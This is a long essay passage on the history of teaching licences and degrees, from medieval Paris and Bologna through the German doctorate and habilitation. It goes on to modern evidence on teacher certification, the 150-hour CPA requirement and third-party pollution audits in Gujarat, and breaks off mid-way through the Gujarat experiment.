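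The masters offered the Dominicans a version that excused them from any statute contrary to their order's rule. The friars again demanded two chairs in return for their consent, and the masters expelled them. When the university's servants came to a Dominican classroom to read out the expulsion, the friars tore up the notice and hit one of the servants until he bled. The rector then tried to read out the expulsion himself. The friars accused him of carrying a weapon and searched him.

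The letter contains no charge of ignorance against the Dominican professors. The oath tested loyalty to the guild, which was reasonable for an association that could protect its members only by acting together. It also helped one group of theologians keep its share of a small number of posts. The friars appealed to the pope, whose support kept them in the university for some years. The quarrel was still going on when Thomas Aquinas, a Dominican, received his licence in 1256. After Pope Alexander IV died in 1261, the masters slowly regained ground, and by 1318 the friars were swearing the oath again.

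### A law doctorate at Bologna

At Bologna, by contrast, the law students formed the university guild and elected its rector, and the professors had to swear to obey him. The doctors of law had separate colleges, which ran the examinations.

After five years of Roman law, the rector could allow a student to lecture on one section of a law book, and after six years on a whole book. When he finished giving these lectures, he became a bachelor without an examination. Finding an audience could be difficult, and some bachelors gave or lent other students money to attend. The doctorate took seven or eight years in Roman law, or ten in Roman and canon law together.

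The private examination was the real test. A doctor first questioned the candidate to make sure he was ready, then presented him to the archdeacon, who licensed teachers at Bologna. Early on the day of the examination, the candidate heard mass and the doctors assigned him two passages of law. He prepared them at home, apparently with help from the doctor who had presented him, and later that day lectured on them before the whole college. Two doctors examined him, and the others could raise objections or ask further questions. They swore that they had not shown him these beforehand. The doctors then decided by majority vote in a secret ballot. The students called the examination "rigorous and tremendous", and their statutes required the examiner to treat the candidate as his own son.

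A man who passed could go on to the public examination, which was almost entirely ceremony. He rode round the city inviting guests. In the cathedral he gave a speech and defended a thesis against student opponents. The archdeacon then licensed him to teach, and a doctor gave him the chair, book, ring and cap. The students escorted him through the streets behind three pipers and four trumpeters.

All of this was expensive. Under fifteenth-century statutes, each doctor received two Bologna pounds at the private examination and one at the public, and the archdeacon received twelve and a half pounds at each. With sixteen doctors in the college of Roman law, these fees alone came to 73 pounds. By comparison, the lowest-paid law professor at Bologna in 1381 earned 100 pounds a year. The candidate also paid the doctors who presented him and minor officials, and gave a banquet. In 1311 a church council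 limited spending on such celebrations to 3,000 silver coins of Tours, or about 500 Bologna pounds, so some families must have been spending more.

Some students passed the private examination at Bologna and then took the doctorate at a cheaper university, although the statutes forbade it. In the sixteenth century a German student, Georg Wagner, wrote that a doctorate cost nearly 50 scudi at Padua and about 28 at Ferrara. He added that Ferrara was popularly known as a refuge for men who knew they were ignorant and were afraid to take a strict examination elsewhere. Both universities conferred the same title of doctor, so an employer had to know which universities were strict.

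A doctorate at Bologna gave its holder less than inception did at Paris. At the private examination the candidate swore to give up the rights that the college reserved for its members, such as voting on future candidates. The college came to admit only citizens of Bologna, who also held most of the best teaching posts. A foreigner could therefore earn a licence valid throughout Christendom but have little chance of a good chair at Bologna.

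Those who did teach at Bologna worked under close supervision. A professor deposited ten pounds with a banker and lost part of it for every day he fell behind the timetable. The rectors appointed a committee of students to report on him, and the city fined him if fewer than five people came to an ordinary lecture.

### How far the training was an apprenticeship

*The Medieval Universities* calls the university "simply a particular kind of trade-gild", and the likeness is strong. A bachelor, like a craftsman in training, spent years under a master and practised the work before he had full rights to it. People who already did the job judged him, made him swear to keep their rules, and charged him for joining. Claude Fauchet, a sixteenth-century French historian, wrote that masons also called a man a bachelor if he had qualified as a master but had not yet taken the oath.

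The arrangement also dealt with a weakness of examinations. A man can prepare for an afternoon of questions, but he will find it harder to hide bad teaching for a year from the master whose school he shares. A Paris bachelor's pupils could hear the same book again from a master, so his mistakes did fairly little harm, and the masters could let him practise on real students before anyone had declared him fit.

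University study differed from a craft apprenticeship in several ways. An apprentice goldsmith usually lived with his master under a contract and paid for his training partly with his work. A student paid fees, could hear several masters and could finish at another university. The apprentice also meant to make a living as a goldsmith, whereas many students wanted the title of master for a career in the church or in government and never intended to teach for long.

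Craft guilds often limited the number of masters to keep prices up. In the Paris arts faculty, by contrast, so many men could teach that the pay was poor, and the faculty had to make graduates stay because too few wanted to. Bologna was more like the guilds. By 1397 its college of Roman law normally allowed only one citizen of Bologna a year to become a doctor, but sons, brothers and nephews of doctors did not count towards the limit.

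Unlike a goldsmith's cup, which other goldsmiths could weigh and test, a disputation left nothing to inspect, so a man's reputation depended on what the people in the room remembered and were willing to say.

### Who failed and who was shut out

Nobody knows what share of candidates failed. Few statutes survive, and they record how masters wanted examinations to work. Lafleur finds that essentially five arts programmes survive from thirteenth-century Paris. Both sets of English rules from 1252 come from a single manuscript, which its owner took to England in 1277. Lafleur suspects that other important documents have disappeared.

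The masters did not always follow their own rules either. In the fifteenth century, Paris often let students from other universities take the bachelor's examination, the licence and the mastership within one year, even if they had not attended lectures on the required books. The French nation legislated against this in 1444, out of jealousy of the new university at Caen.

The oaths about failing the unworthy suggest that some candidates did fail, and that others passed when they should not have. The eminent Bologna lawyer Francis Accursius obtained a papal absolution for gifts that he and his father had taken from candidates. Few candidates may have failed even an honest final examination. A Bologna doctor tested his candidate privately before presenting him, and a Paris student had to get through determination first. Weak students who gave up, ran out of money or took their masters' advice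 to wait would not appear in a list of failures.

Cost excluded some men who might have passed. The universities made small allowances for poverty. Bologna waived the doctoral fees for one poor student a year, and at Paris a richer student probably sometimes paid a poorer one's determination expenses. But a student also needed money to live on for six years or more before he earned a master's income, and in theology for much longer.

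Women could not take degrees. At Paris and the other northern universities, scholars counted as clergy for many purposes, and masters could not marry. The licence also affected women outside the university. In 1322 the Paris medical faculty prosecuted Jacoba Felicie for practising medicine without a licence. Patients testified that she had cured them after other physicians had failed, but the church court forbade her to practise, on pain of excommunication and a fine, because she had no licence and no way to get one.

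In their usual form, the ceremonies also excluded practising Jews and other non-Christians. A candidate at Bologna heard mass before his examination and received his licence in a cathedral, in the name of the Trinity. At Paris even the examiners swore on the Bible. A Jewish physician might know Galen, the main medical authority, as well as any examiner, but he could not earn the licence without taking part in Christian worship.

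## How the right to teach became a research degree, 1500 to 1920

After the Reformation, universities also began to exclude Christians of other denominations. In 1564 Pope Pius IV ordered that anyone taking a degree must first profess the Catholic faith. Protestant rulers and universities set their own tests. From 1581 Oxford made new students subscribe to the Thirty-Nine Articles, the doctrines of the Church of England, and Parliament did not abolish the last religious tests for non-theological degrees there until 1871. In principle, the licence had once entitled its holder to teach throughout Christendom, but it was now of little use to a Catholic doctor at a Lutheran university such as Wittenberg.

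Some governments let students avoid the religious tests, partly because foreign students brought money. In 1616 the Venetian Republic set up a board at Padua that conferred degrees in the republic's name instead of the pope's. Protestants and Jews could graduate through it.

### Doctors who did not teach

Most graduates did not plan to teach, and universities needed them as teachers less and less. Medieval Paris had depended on new masters for its lectures. During the sixteenth century, salaried professors and college tutors took over much of this work across Europe, and universities excused new masters from the duty to lecture. A doctor still had permission to teach, but he usually needed a paid post to make a living from it, and a ruler, a city or a college decided who got one. Appointments did not always depend on learning. In 1724 C. C. Neufeldt more or less bought himself an associate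 professorship in literary history at Königsberg, according to Kant in the Classroom, a website about Kant's lectures.

At Heidelberg, the statutes of 1672 required a new doctor to give a public inaugural lecture, much as a medieval master had done at his inception. Schroeder (2018), in *Theodor Mommsen, die Heidelberger Juristische Fakultät und ihre „Doktorfabrik“*, finds that this lecture quietly disappeared during the eighteenth century. The expenses remained, and they could far exceed the 32 gulden that the statutes had set as the price of a doctorate. In 1766 the doctorates of two brothers cost 443½ gulden, including 19 for music, 18 for gloves for the guests and 3 for ringing the great bell. By then candidates had stopped giving their examiners pyramids of decorated sugar, because the professors hardly ate any.

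In most German states, a legal education normally ended with a university examination for the licentiate or doctorate, until governments introduced their own examinations in the first half of the nineteenth century. After that, a doctorate in law gave its holder neither a teaching post nor entry to legal practice, but many people were still willing to pay for the title.

### The seminar and the dissertation

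The new purpose of the degree came mainly from the philosophy faculties, which had grown out of the medieval arts faculties and taught subjects from Greek to chemistry. In *On the Ironic Specimen of the Doctor of Philosophy*, the historian William Clark calls the Doctor of Philosophy a "nonmedieval academic figure" who emerged slowly in early modern Germany. Masters of arts had traditionally ranked below doctors of theology, law and medicine. The newer title gave scholars in the arts and sciences equal rank with them, and it became generally recognised in the nineteenth century, as their subjects became professions.

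A doctoral dissertation was usually a short text printed for a disputation, and was not yet evidence of research. Until near the end of the eighteenth century, the professor often wrote it himself, and Schroeder notes that students paid considerable sums for this. A candidate who defended his professor's text showed that he could argue in Latin, a skill medieval bachelors also had.

Students learned to write their own papers in the seminar. Göttingen opened one in the late 1730s to prepare a few students as schoolteachers of Greek and Latin. The members took turns explaining difficult passages, wrote papers on them and defended the papers against one another. The classicist Friedrich August Wolf started a seminar at Halle in 1787, and August Boeckh started another at Berlin in 1812. Most members still went on to teach in schools, but the exercises had become training in scholarship.

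For example, a student at a lecture on a medieval battle would write down the date the professor gave. In the exercises that the historian Leopold von Ranke held in Berlin, he would work out the date himself by comparing chronicles. If two chronicles agreed, he had to find out whether one chronicler had copied the other, because a copy would not be independent evidence. His conclusion might interest only a few dozen people, but it could be new, and he could print it as a dissertation.

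Historians have often credited this change to Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian official who planned the University of Berlin, which opened in 1810. Humboldt wrote that professors and students were both there for the sake of scholarship. In *Academic Charisma and the Origins of the Research University*, Clark argues instead that market forces and bureaucracy produced the research university, along with a new kind of academic who wanted to prove his originality and become famous by publishing. According to a review of the book in Times Higher Education, *Princelings, plutocracy and peregrinations* (2006), this process began at Göttingen and continued at Berlin.

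The dates support Clark, since Göttingen had a seminar some seventy years before Humboldt made any plans. His explanation also makes practical sense. A minister filling a chair could not easily sit through the candidates' lectures, but he could find out what they had published and what other scholars thought of it. A famous professor also attracted fee-paying students from other states.

Berlin made its doctorate difficult. Every candidate had to submit a printed dissertation, defend it and pass an oral examination, all in Latin. Between 1832 and 1865 its philosophy faculty awarded only 370 doctorates, although it was one of the largest in Germany.

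Apprenticeship continued after the right to teach became a research degree. The Paris bachelor had learned to lecture in his master's school. In the laboratory that Justus von Liebig ran at Giessen from the 1820s, chemistry students learned to do research by working on problems he gave them. Doctoral students still learn from a supervisor who has already done research.

Medieval masters had tested candidates on the set books, but examiners of a research dissertation asked whether the candidate had found out something that was not in those books. Distant scholars could also inspect a printed dissertation, which they could not do with a disputation.

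### Degrees by post

Students who disliked Berlin's rules could graduate from a university with easier ones. Karl Marx had studied in Berlin since 1836, but in 1841 he sent a handwritten dissertation in German to the University of Jena, which posted him a doctorate. Jena awarded the degree *in absentia*, meaning that the candidate did not have to appear in person, and Marx never visited the university.

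Schroeder writes that Marx wanted to buy the title rather than earn it. That is a little unfair, because scholars still read his dissertation on two Greek theories of atoms. But the professors at Jena never questioned him, so they had no good way to tell whether he had written it.

Jena's philosophy faculty awarded nearly 1,900 doctorates between 1832 and 1865, about five times as many as Berlin's. Jena's law faculty awarded 285, and only 20 of those candidates took an oral examination. Professors at small, poor universities lived partly on candidates' fees, so an examiner who turned people away reduced his own income. Agents advertised for customers in newspapers, and some also sold dissertations.

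In 1858 the rector of the University of Berlin, Adolf Friedrich Rudorff, asked every German university to adopt common rules. These would require each candidate to take an oral examination, defend his work and publish his dissertation, and would abolish degrees in absentia. The other Prussian universities agreed. Elsewhere, some faculties wanted to keep awarding degrees by post to foreigners or self-taught men. Others refused even to tell Berlin what their rules were, and Rudorff's colleagues gave up the effort.

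### Mommsen's attack of 1876

The issue returned when the University of Rostock awarded a philosophy doctorate for a dissertation copied from lecture notes. Theodor Mommsen, a famous historian of Rome and professor in Berlin, responded in January 1876 with an article called "The German Pseudo-Doctors". He attacked faculties that gave a doctorate to anyone who sent in an adequate piece of work, declared it his own and paid the fee.

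In April Mommsen turned to Heidelberg and Giessen, where a candidate had to appear in person but could avoid printing a dissertation. He called the men who graduated this way "secret" doctors, because nobody outside the faculty could check what they had done. He proposed an association of universities under Prussian leadership, with strict common standards. The member states would refuse to recognise doctorates from universities that stayed out.

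Rudolf Heinze, the dean of law at Heidelberg, replied that a dissertation was necessary only for those seeking to join the guild of scholars. He thought other candidates could show their knowledge better in a strict oral examination, and that their dissertations often seemed plagiarised. His colleague Johann Caspar Bluntschli added that the great number of dissertations had never enriched scholarship. Both men objected to letting a Prussian minister run universities in other states.

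Bernhard Stade, a theologian at Giessen, sided with Mommsen against his own university in the Die Grenzboten article *Die neuesten Stimmen über die Reform der Doctorpromotion*. He argued that an oral examination could show that a candidate knew certain things, but not that he could do scholarly work, since anyone who had run a seminar had met students with excellent memories and no judgement. Heinze had defended oral examinations partly because the public could attend them. Stade replied that in a small university town the public was at best a few fellow students who came when the weather was bad and they had nothing better to do. If the faculty printed the dissertation, every specialist in the subject could judge whether it had deserved to pass.

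Stade did not think absence was the main problem. He claimed that Göttingen and Leipzig gave degrees in absentia only for printed work that advanced its subject, usually to older men who already held respectable posts, and that these degrees were worth more than the ones Heidelberg awarded in person. His account seems generous, given Schroeder's count of 304 such doctorates at Leipzig between 1849 and 1865.

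Mommsen's two requirements worked best together. An oral examination could expose a candidate who had bought his dissertation, and if the dissertation was printed, readers could see when examiners had passed a bad one.

The Prussian minister of education, Adalbert Falk, refused to negotiate common rules. He feared that some universities would follow them on paper while still passing ignorant candidates. Without a shared supervisor, nobody could stop this, yet Prussia would have to treat all the degrees as equal. Medieval universities had made a similar complaint about one another's licences.

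Universities reformed anyway, one at a time. Rostock abolished degrees in absentia almost at once. Giessen made the printed dissertation and the oral examination compulsory from 1877, and Göttingen's law faculty required printing from 1887.

Heidelberg's law faculty held out longest against requiring a dissertation. In 1877–78 it stopped serving champagne to the examiners during oral examinations, in case its opponents told the newspapers. By the end of the century each candidate paid 492 marks, of which 392 went to the professors. A professor earned about 5,000 marks a year on average from these fees, more than half of a full professor's salary. When the government of Baden asked about the rules in 1899, the faculty said that most dissertations showed only that a candidate could copy extracts and repeat other people's opinions. It preferred to have candidates interpret two passages of law.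 The criticism was reasonable for many dissertations, but the professors had a large financial interest in easy degrees.

By 1900 Heidelberg was the only one of Germany's 21 law faculties that would confer a doctorate without a printed dissertation. In 1902 representatives of the German universities met at Oberhof in Thuringia and agreed on minimum standards for law doctorates, which did not cover fees. From 1 October 1903 every candidate in the German Empire needed a published dissertation and a thorough oral examination.

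### The licence to teach as habilitation

Germans with a doctorate had to qualify again before they could lecture at a university. The two steps were already separate in 1755, when Immanuel Kant qualified at Königsberg. He received his master's degree in June for a Latin essay on fire, but had to defend another dissertation in September before he could begin lecturing. He then taught for fifteen years as a *Privatdozent*, a lecturer paid from his students' fees, before he obtained a chair.

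This second qualification became the habilitation. The University of Berlin wrote it into its statutes in 1816, and other universities adopted similar rules. A candidate typically submitted another piece of research, gave a trial lecture and answered the faculty's questions about it. If he satisfied the faculty, he received the *venia legendi*, Latin for "permission to lecture".

The habilitation was therefore a closer descendant of the *licentia docendi* than the doctorate was. This is why Heidelberg could be relaxed about doctorates. In its 1858 reply to Berlin, the university said that only candidates for habilitation should have to write and defend a dissertation. The professors took more care in admitting future colleagues than in granting a title that most holders would use socially.

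The word "licentiate" also survived in theology, where a man with that degree could seek habilitation. Theology faculties mostly gave the doctorate as an honour, without an examination.

The new permission was narrower than the medieval one, because it covered a particular subject at a particular university. Its holder could also lose it for reasons unrelated to his learning. Leo Arons taught physics at Berlin as a Privatdozent and belonged to the Social Democratic Party. His faculty refused to dismiss him. In 1898 Prussia passed a law that gave the government power to discipline Privatdozenten, and in 1900 it removed Arons.

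The mathematician Emmy Noether had the opposite problem, because her doctorate certified that she could do research but gave her no right to teach. She earned it at Erlangen in 1907, and in 1915 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Felix Klein brought her to Göttingen and supported her application for habilitation, but Prussian rules barred women. For several years she lectured in courses announced under Hilbert's name. She received her own permission to teach in 1919, after she had published one of the most important theorems in mathematical physics.

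### The degree goes abroad

Thousands of Americans studied in Germany during the nineteenth century, and American universities wanted to keep such students at home. Yale awarded the first three American PhDs in 1861. One of the three recipients, James Morris Whiton, submitted a thesis of six handwritten pages, so the United States adopted the German title before it adopted the German standard. Johns Hopkins, which opened in Baltimore in 1876, copied the German training more fully. It built its programme around graduate students and gave them seminars, laboratories and paid fellowships.

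British universities were slower to adopt the research doctorate. They already awarded higher doctorates to established scholars with a body of published work, and Durham introduced such degrees in science and letters in 1882. In 1917, during the war with Germany, Oxford created a research doctorate for younger scholars, partly to attract Americans who might once have gone to Berlin. Other British universities soon did the same.

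Neither country adopted the habilitation. American colleges had no separate licence to ask for as evidence that someone was fit to teach, and many began asking for the PhD instead.

### William James and the "Ph.D. Octopus"

The philosopher William James, who taught at Harvard, objected to this in his March 1903 essay "The Ph.D. Octopus". He described a brilliant former philosophy student who had been appointed to teach English literature at another college. When the college's governors discovered that he had no PhD, its president told him to get one from Harvard or lose the job.

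The man spent the spring writing a thesis in metaphysics when he might have been preparing his literature classes. James and his colleagues found it original but rejected it because it lacked the expected scholarly apparatus. They told the college that he was one of the strongest men they had ever dealt with, but the college replied that it required a PhD regardless of his ability. After more correspondence, he kept his post for a year on condition that he obtain the degree, which he did the following spring.

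James accepted that the degree encouraged research but denied that it showed anyone could teach. A doctoral examination took no account of a candidate's character or manner, which could make him fail as a teacher, so a sensible college had to make private inquiries about him anyway. Colleges also let doctors in one subject teach another, as this one had been happy to do, which weakened the defence that the degree at least ruled out people who did not know their subject. James thought colleges mainly wanted impressive titles in their catalogues.

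He also worried about conscientious students of modest talent who needed the degree for a job. Universities attracted them with advertisements and then failed them, some of them in middle age, for lacking intellectual distinction. He suggested giving the doctorate to anyone who had worked patiently at a subject for long enough. Teachers without one could rely on letters from their professors.

Under that last proposal, a letter from William James would have impressed any college in America, but a student whose professor was unknown would have been no better off than the pupil of an obscure master in twelfth-century Paris. A degree gives such students a credential that strangers will recognise.

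### Whether good researchers teach better

James relied on experience and one anecdote. Later researchers measured whether academics who do more or better research also teach better, a question close to his claim.

The best-known study is Hattie and Marsh's *The relationship between research and teaching* (1996), which they looked back on in *One Journey to Unravel the Relationship Between Research and Teaching* (2004). It was a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies, and covered 498 correlations between measures of research and measures of teaching from 58 studies. The weighted average correlation was 0.06, where 0 would mean that the two had no linear relationship and 1 that they rose together perfectly. The two measures therefore shared about 0.4 per cent of their variation, which is the square of the correlation. The result did not depend on the type of university,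 the subject or how researchers had measured teaching or research.

Critics said that Hattie and Marsh had missed something, so they surveyed 182 academics in 20 departments of one university. The correlation between students' overall ratings of a teacher and the teacher's number of publications was 0.03, and it stayed close to zero even among academics who believed that their research helped their teaching.

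A correlation of zero means that a department should contain some excellent researchers who teach well and others who teach badly, and that nobody can tell which is which from a list of publications. Hattie and Marsh warn that people often misread this result as evidence that good researchers teach badly.

Many of the older studies asked students to rate their teachers, and students may reward charm or easy marks. Education Next's *Are Great Teachers Poor Scholars?* (2017) describes a study at Northwestern University that avoided this problem. The researchers followed 15,662 first-year students and measured how well they did in later courses in the same subject, compared with what their test scores and other grades predicted. They also counted how many students each teacher drew into majoring in the subject. Among 170 tenured professors, neither measure was related to research prizes or to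 how widely other scholars cited the professor's work. These professors all had tenure at a leading research university, though, so none were weak researchers by ordinary standards.

The effect of a tutor's research success on students' grades may depend on the level of the course. *Are good researchers also good teachers?* (Palali, van Elk and colleagues, 2017) used 5,934 grades from the classes of 83 tutors at Maastricht University in the Netherlands. A computer randomly assigned students in the same course to different tutors, and everyone took the same examination. Master's students scored about 0.4 points higher, on a ten-point scale, if their tutor had published in a top journal in the previous four years. Bachelor's students gained nothing measurable, and the total number of a tutor's publications made no difference to either group. Master's students did not rate the successful researchers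 any higher, so they may not have noticed the benefit.

The Maastricht finding is plausible, because a master's course is often close to the teacher's own research. But it comes from one business school and only from students who filled in evaluation forms, and these students tended to have higher grades. The estimate also became much less precise when Palali and colleagues controlled for the tutors' academic rank.

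Other studies have produced conflicting results. At a public university in Spain, Martín-Montaner, Pérez-Amaral and colleagues (2015) found that teaching quality was about 20 per cent higher among researchers than non-researchers, and that teachers who did no research were five times as likely as the rest to be among the worst. At Bocconi University in Italy, where students were also assigned to professors at random, an earlier study described by Palali and colleagues found that more productive researchers tended to teach less effectively, although another measure of research gave no clear result. A recent review, *Research productivity as a predictor of professional performance in higher education teachers* (2026), covered 16 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and found no agreement among them on whether research output improves teaching at all.

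On the whole this supports James, at least for the introductory courses that most American college teachers gave in his day. A college that chose its teachers by their research would do little better than chance at finding good ones. The Spanish result suggests that colleges could still treat a lack of research as a warning sign, since a lecturer who does none may have lost touch with the subject. But these studies compared academics by what they published, and many of those academics probably already had doctorates. The college in James's story had to choose between a gifted man without a PhD and a less gifted man with one, so a direct test of his complaint would have to compare teachers like those two.

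## What modern licences did to the quality of teachers and auditors, 1896 to 2026

In early 1896, anyone in New York could call himself a public accountant, and merchants had trouble telling an expert from a self-employed bookkeeper. A state law of 17 April 1896 reserved the title "certified public accountant" and the letters C.P.A. for people with a certificate from the regents, who oversaw education in the state. The law made it a crime for anyone else to use the title or the letters.

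An applicant had to be over 21, of good moral character, and a US citizen or on the way to becoming one. He then took an examination, and after 1897 the three examiners had to be certified accountants. The auditing paper in the University of the State of New York's *14th accountant examination, June 24, 1903* (1903) had fifteen questions, of which candidates answered ten. The regents could waive the examination for people who had already practised in the state for more than a year, much as the papal legate had exempted existing teachers at Montpellier in 1220. They could charge only what the examinations cost, and any surplus went to the state treasurer, so they had no reason to sell certificates in the way that the chancellors of Paris had sold licences.

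New York had created a certification rather than a licence, so uncertified accountants could still advertise and work. The Banking Law Journal's *Certified public accountants. (C.P.A.)* (1896) conceded this but expected the public to treat them like quack doctors. The accountants who had pressed for the law belonged to an association founded in 1887 as "a society or guild for their mutual benefit and advantage". They wanted fewer incompetent rivals, and perhaps fewer rivals of any kind. Nearly every bank in the state also supported the law, because banks wanted accounts they could trust.

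The certificate later became a licence for one kind of work. According to *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021), only a certified public accountant may now audit the financial statements of an American public company.

### The case for licensing and the case against

The main economic argument for licensing is that buyers often cannot judge what they are buying. Suppose a careful audit costs the auditor $8,000 and is worth $10,000 to the client, while a careless one costs $3,000 and is worth $4,000. Half the auditors are careful, but clients cannot tell which half, so they will pay no more than the average value, $7,000. Careful auditors would lose $1,000 on every job at that price, so they leave the trade. Once clients realise that only careless auditors remain, they offer $4,000 at most. Clients can then no longer buy a careful audit, although they would gladly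 have paid the $8,000 it costs.

An examination that careless auditors fail would solve this problem. Careful auditors could again charge between $8,000 and $10,000. A voluntary certificate might work just as well if clients looked for it. Anyone who wanted a cheap audit could still buy one.

The case for compulsory licensing is stronger when bad work harms people other than the client. Investors rely on a company's audited accounts but do not hire the auditor. A company that is hiding its losses may prefer a careless auditor, and a voluntary certificate would not stop it from hiring one.

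The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that professions use licensing to keep out competitors and raise their own incomes. Suppose a state makes new auditors study for an extra year, which costs each of them $40,000 in fees and lost wages and teaches them nothing useful. To recover this over ten years, ignoring interest, a newcomer needs another $4,000 a year. At twenty audits a year, that is $200 an audit, so newcomers will stay out of the profession until the price has risen by that much. Existing auditors, whom the rule exempts, can charge the extra $200 too. If a thousand of them each do twenty audits a year, together they collect an extra $4 million a year for the same work.

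Economists on both sides expect a stricter licence to reduce the number of people who enter a profession, but they disagree about who stays away. If able people find study easy, a longer course will mainly put off weak candidates. But able people also tend to have the best-paid alternatives, so a year of study costs them more in lost earnings, and some may choose another career.

### Teachers in New York City

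American states have traditionally required future schoolteachers to study full-time for one or two years in an approved programme (Kane, Rockoff and Staiger, 2008). New York City could not find enough people who had done so. Between 1999 and 2005 it hired more than 50,000 new teachers, and the Hoover Institution reports that over half of them were uncertified or had certificates from shorter, alternative programmes. The largest of these programmes was the city's own Teaching Fellows. Teach for America, a non-profit that places graduates in schools for a couple of years, supplied other teachers.

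Because of this shortage, certified and uncertified teachers were doing the same job in the same city, which allowed a comparison much closer to William James's complaint than the studies of professors' publications. In the working paper behind their article, *What Does Certification Tell Us About Teacher Effectiveness?* (2006), Kane and colleagues matched pupils in grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages eight to fourteen) to their mathematics and reading teachers. They used test results from 1998 to 2005 to compare how much progress pupils made with each kind of teacher.

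On average, the type of certificate made little difference to pupils' scores, a few hundredths of a standard deviation at most. Differences between teachers with the same type of certificate were much larger and persisted from year to year. A school could better predict how good a teacher would be from her first two years in the classroom than from her certificate.

Kane and colleagues also considered turnover, since many Teach for America recruits leave early and new teachers are usually less effective than experienced ones. They calculated that these recruits would need to be only slightly better in their first year to make up for this.

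These results do not show that anyone can teach, because the city still chose whom to hire and Teach for America rejected most of its applicants. The researchers also measured only test scores, so they could have missed benefits of training in pupils' behaviour or in untested subjects. But among the people New York considered hiring, a year or two of required study was a poor guide to who would teach well. The medieval masters who watched a bachelor teach for a year before letting him finish seem to have had a better way to judge.

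That method is harder to apply to auditors. Pupils take a test every year, so a school can identify a bad teacher fairly soon. A careless audit may look exactly like a careful one unless the company later collapses.

### A fifth year for accountants

In the 1980s several American companies, including Penn Square Bank in Oklahoma, failed soon after their auditors had approved their accounts. Congress held hearings, and the accountants' professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), tried to prevent new federal regulation by reforming the profession. One of its main reforms was to make future members study for longer.

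Accountants had usually needed 120 semester hours of college courses, which take about four years. The AICPA wanted 150, which effectively meant a fifth year. In 1988, 84 per cent of its voting members supported the change, which would apply only to people who joined later. Florida had already adopted the rule in 1983, and by 2015 every state had followed.

The rule benefited colleges, but it set few requirements for what candidates studied in the extra year. Many states required no more accounting courses than before, so a student could meet the rule with a second major or with unconnected courses outside any degree. In Oklahoma, a bill that required graduate courses failed after four-year universities, which could not offer them, lobbied against it. The bill passed once legislators allowed any higher-level courses.

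States adopted the rule in different years, so Barrios could compare states that had it with those that did not yet. He counted first-time examination candidates from each university between 1984 and 2004, and used a method called difference-in-differences to test whether numbers changed more in states that had just adopted the rule than in the others over the same period. He also allowed for each university's long-term trend.

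The rule reduced the number of first-time candidates by about 15 per cent. The number had risen by 21 per cent in the year before the rule took effect, as students hurried to avoid it.

Barrios also found that the number of candidates who failed all four sections of the examination fell by 14 per cent, but these people would not have become accountants anyway. The number who passed all four at the first attempt fell by 10 per cent. The two figures are too close to show that weak candidates were more likely to stay away than strong ones.

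The average number of candidates at each university who passed everything at once fell from 3.75 per sitting without the rule to 2.87 with it. Their average share of all candidates rose from 16 to 17 per cent, but only because the number of failures fell even faster. A state board that looked only at pass rates could therefore have thought that the rule was working.

To find out whether the accountants who did qualify were better, Barrios collected the online résumés of 17,592 accountants from eleven states. He matched people who had to meet the rule with people of the same sex who started work in the same year in states where it did not yet apply. Accountants with the extra year were not promoted faster, did not become partners sooner and did not stay longer at their firms. They were also no more likely to remain in public accounting, although supporters had said that the rule would attract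 more committed people.

Supporters had also expected the extra year to improve communication, so Barrios examined how accountants described their jobs on their résumés. Those with the extra year wrote slightly shorter descriptions that were no more complex. Résumé descriptions are a weak test of whether an accountant can explain a problem to a client.

The career evidence has its own weaknesses, because people write their own résumés and promotion is only an indirect sign of good auditing. Firms also promote people partly by comparing them with their colleagues. If the rule had improved every new accountant in Florida equally, they would still have had to compete with each other for the same senior jobs. Barrios argues that good accountants could have moved to another firm, and he found that people with master's degrees did get promoted faster, so his data could detect some differences.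 The estimates are also consistent with modest effects, ranging from 71 fewer days in public accounting to 217 more.

His evidence that the rule kept people out is stronger than his evidence that it failed to improve those who remained. Still, he could not find the visible improvement that the rule's supporters had promised in return for a year of each student's time.

Sutherland (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor*, reports that the fall in entry was 13 per cent greater among minority candidates than among others. Evidence on parents' incomes and financial aid suggests that money was the reason. A race-neutral requirement can still exclude people whose families cannot pay for another year of study, just as the long medieval arts course kept out students who could not support themselves.

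Barrios had no wage data and so could not test Friedman's prediction that existing accountants would profit. They may not always do so. Later research described in Chicago Booth's *Have we been overtraining accountants* indicates that specialised education can reduce the extra pay accountants expect from a licence.

States began to relax the rule in January 2025, when Ohio passed the first of a series of laws covered in CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths* (2025). The new laws typically let candidates replace the fifth year of study with a second year of work, though they still need a bachelor's degree and must pass the examination. The AICPA, which had campaigned for the fifth year, and the national association of state accountancy boards approved this alternative in May 2025.

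As of 28 August 2026, the Minnesota Society of CPAs' *When new pathways go into effect for each state* listed 44 states with new routes to a CPA licence. By the dates it gives, the routes would be open in 39 of these states by early December and in the other five (Arizona, California, Colorado, Illinois and Indiana) by 1 January 2027. Florida, Maine, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Dakota and Wyoming were not on the list.

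Most of the laws keep the 150-hour route as an option. New York's new route restores one that existed before 2009, according to The Trusted Professional's *Hochul Signs CPA Licensure Pathway Bill*. States changed their rules mainly because firms could not find enough accountants, not because research had persuaded them that the fifth year was useless.

Some employers still prefer accountants with 150 hours of college credit. A graduate in Illinois told CFO Dive that recruiters wanted students to complete the 150 hours. Another, who was going to work in New York, planned to complete them in case he later moved to a state such as Florida. Medieval masters had a similar problem when a university did not accept their licence, even though it was valid throughout Christendom.

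### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The AICPA had responded to bad audits by asking for more education, which makes sense if auditors miss problems because they know too little. But an auditor may also see a problem and leave it out of the report because the company he audits pays him. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that separated these two explanations unusually well.

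Gujarat required industrial plants that could cause serious pollution to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor approved by the state regulator. The auditor visited the plant, measured pollutants in its air emissions and waste water, and sent a report to the regulator. An auditor who reported a violation could expect the plant to hire somebody else the next year.

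Working with the regulator, the researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups for two years. Plants in one group continued to choose and pay their auditors. In the other group, the researchers made several changes together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not look for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool. The fee was fixed and was high enough to cover a proper audit, which the usual market price often was not.
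- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
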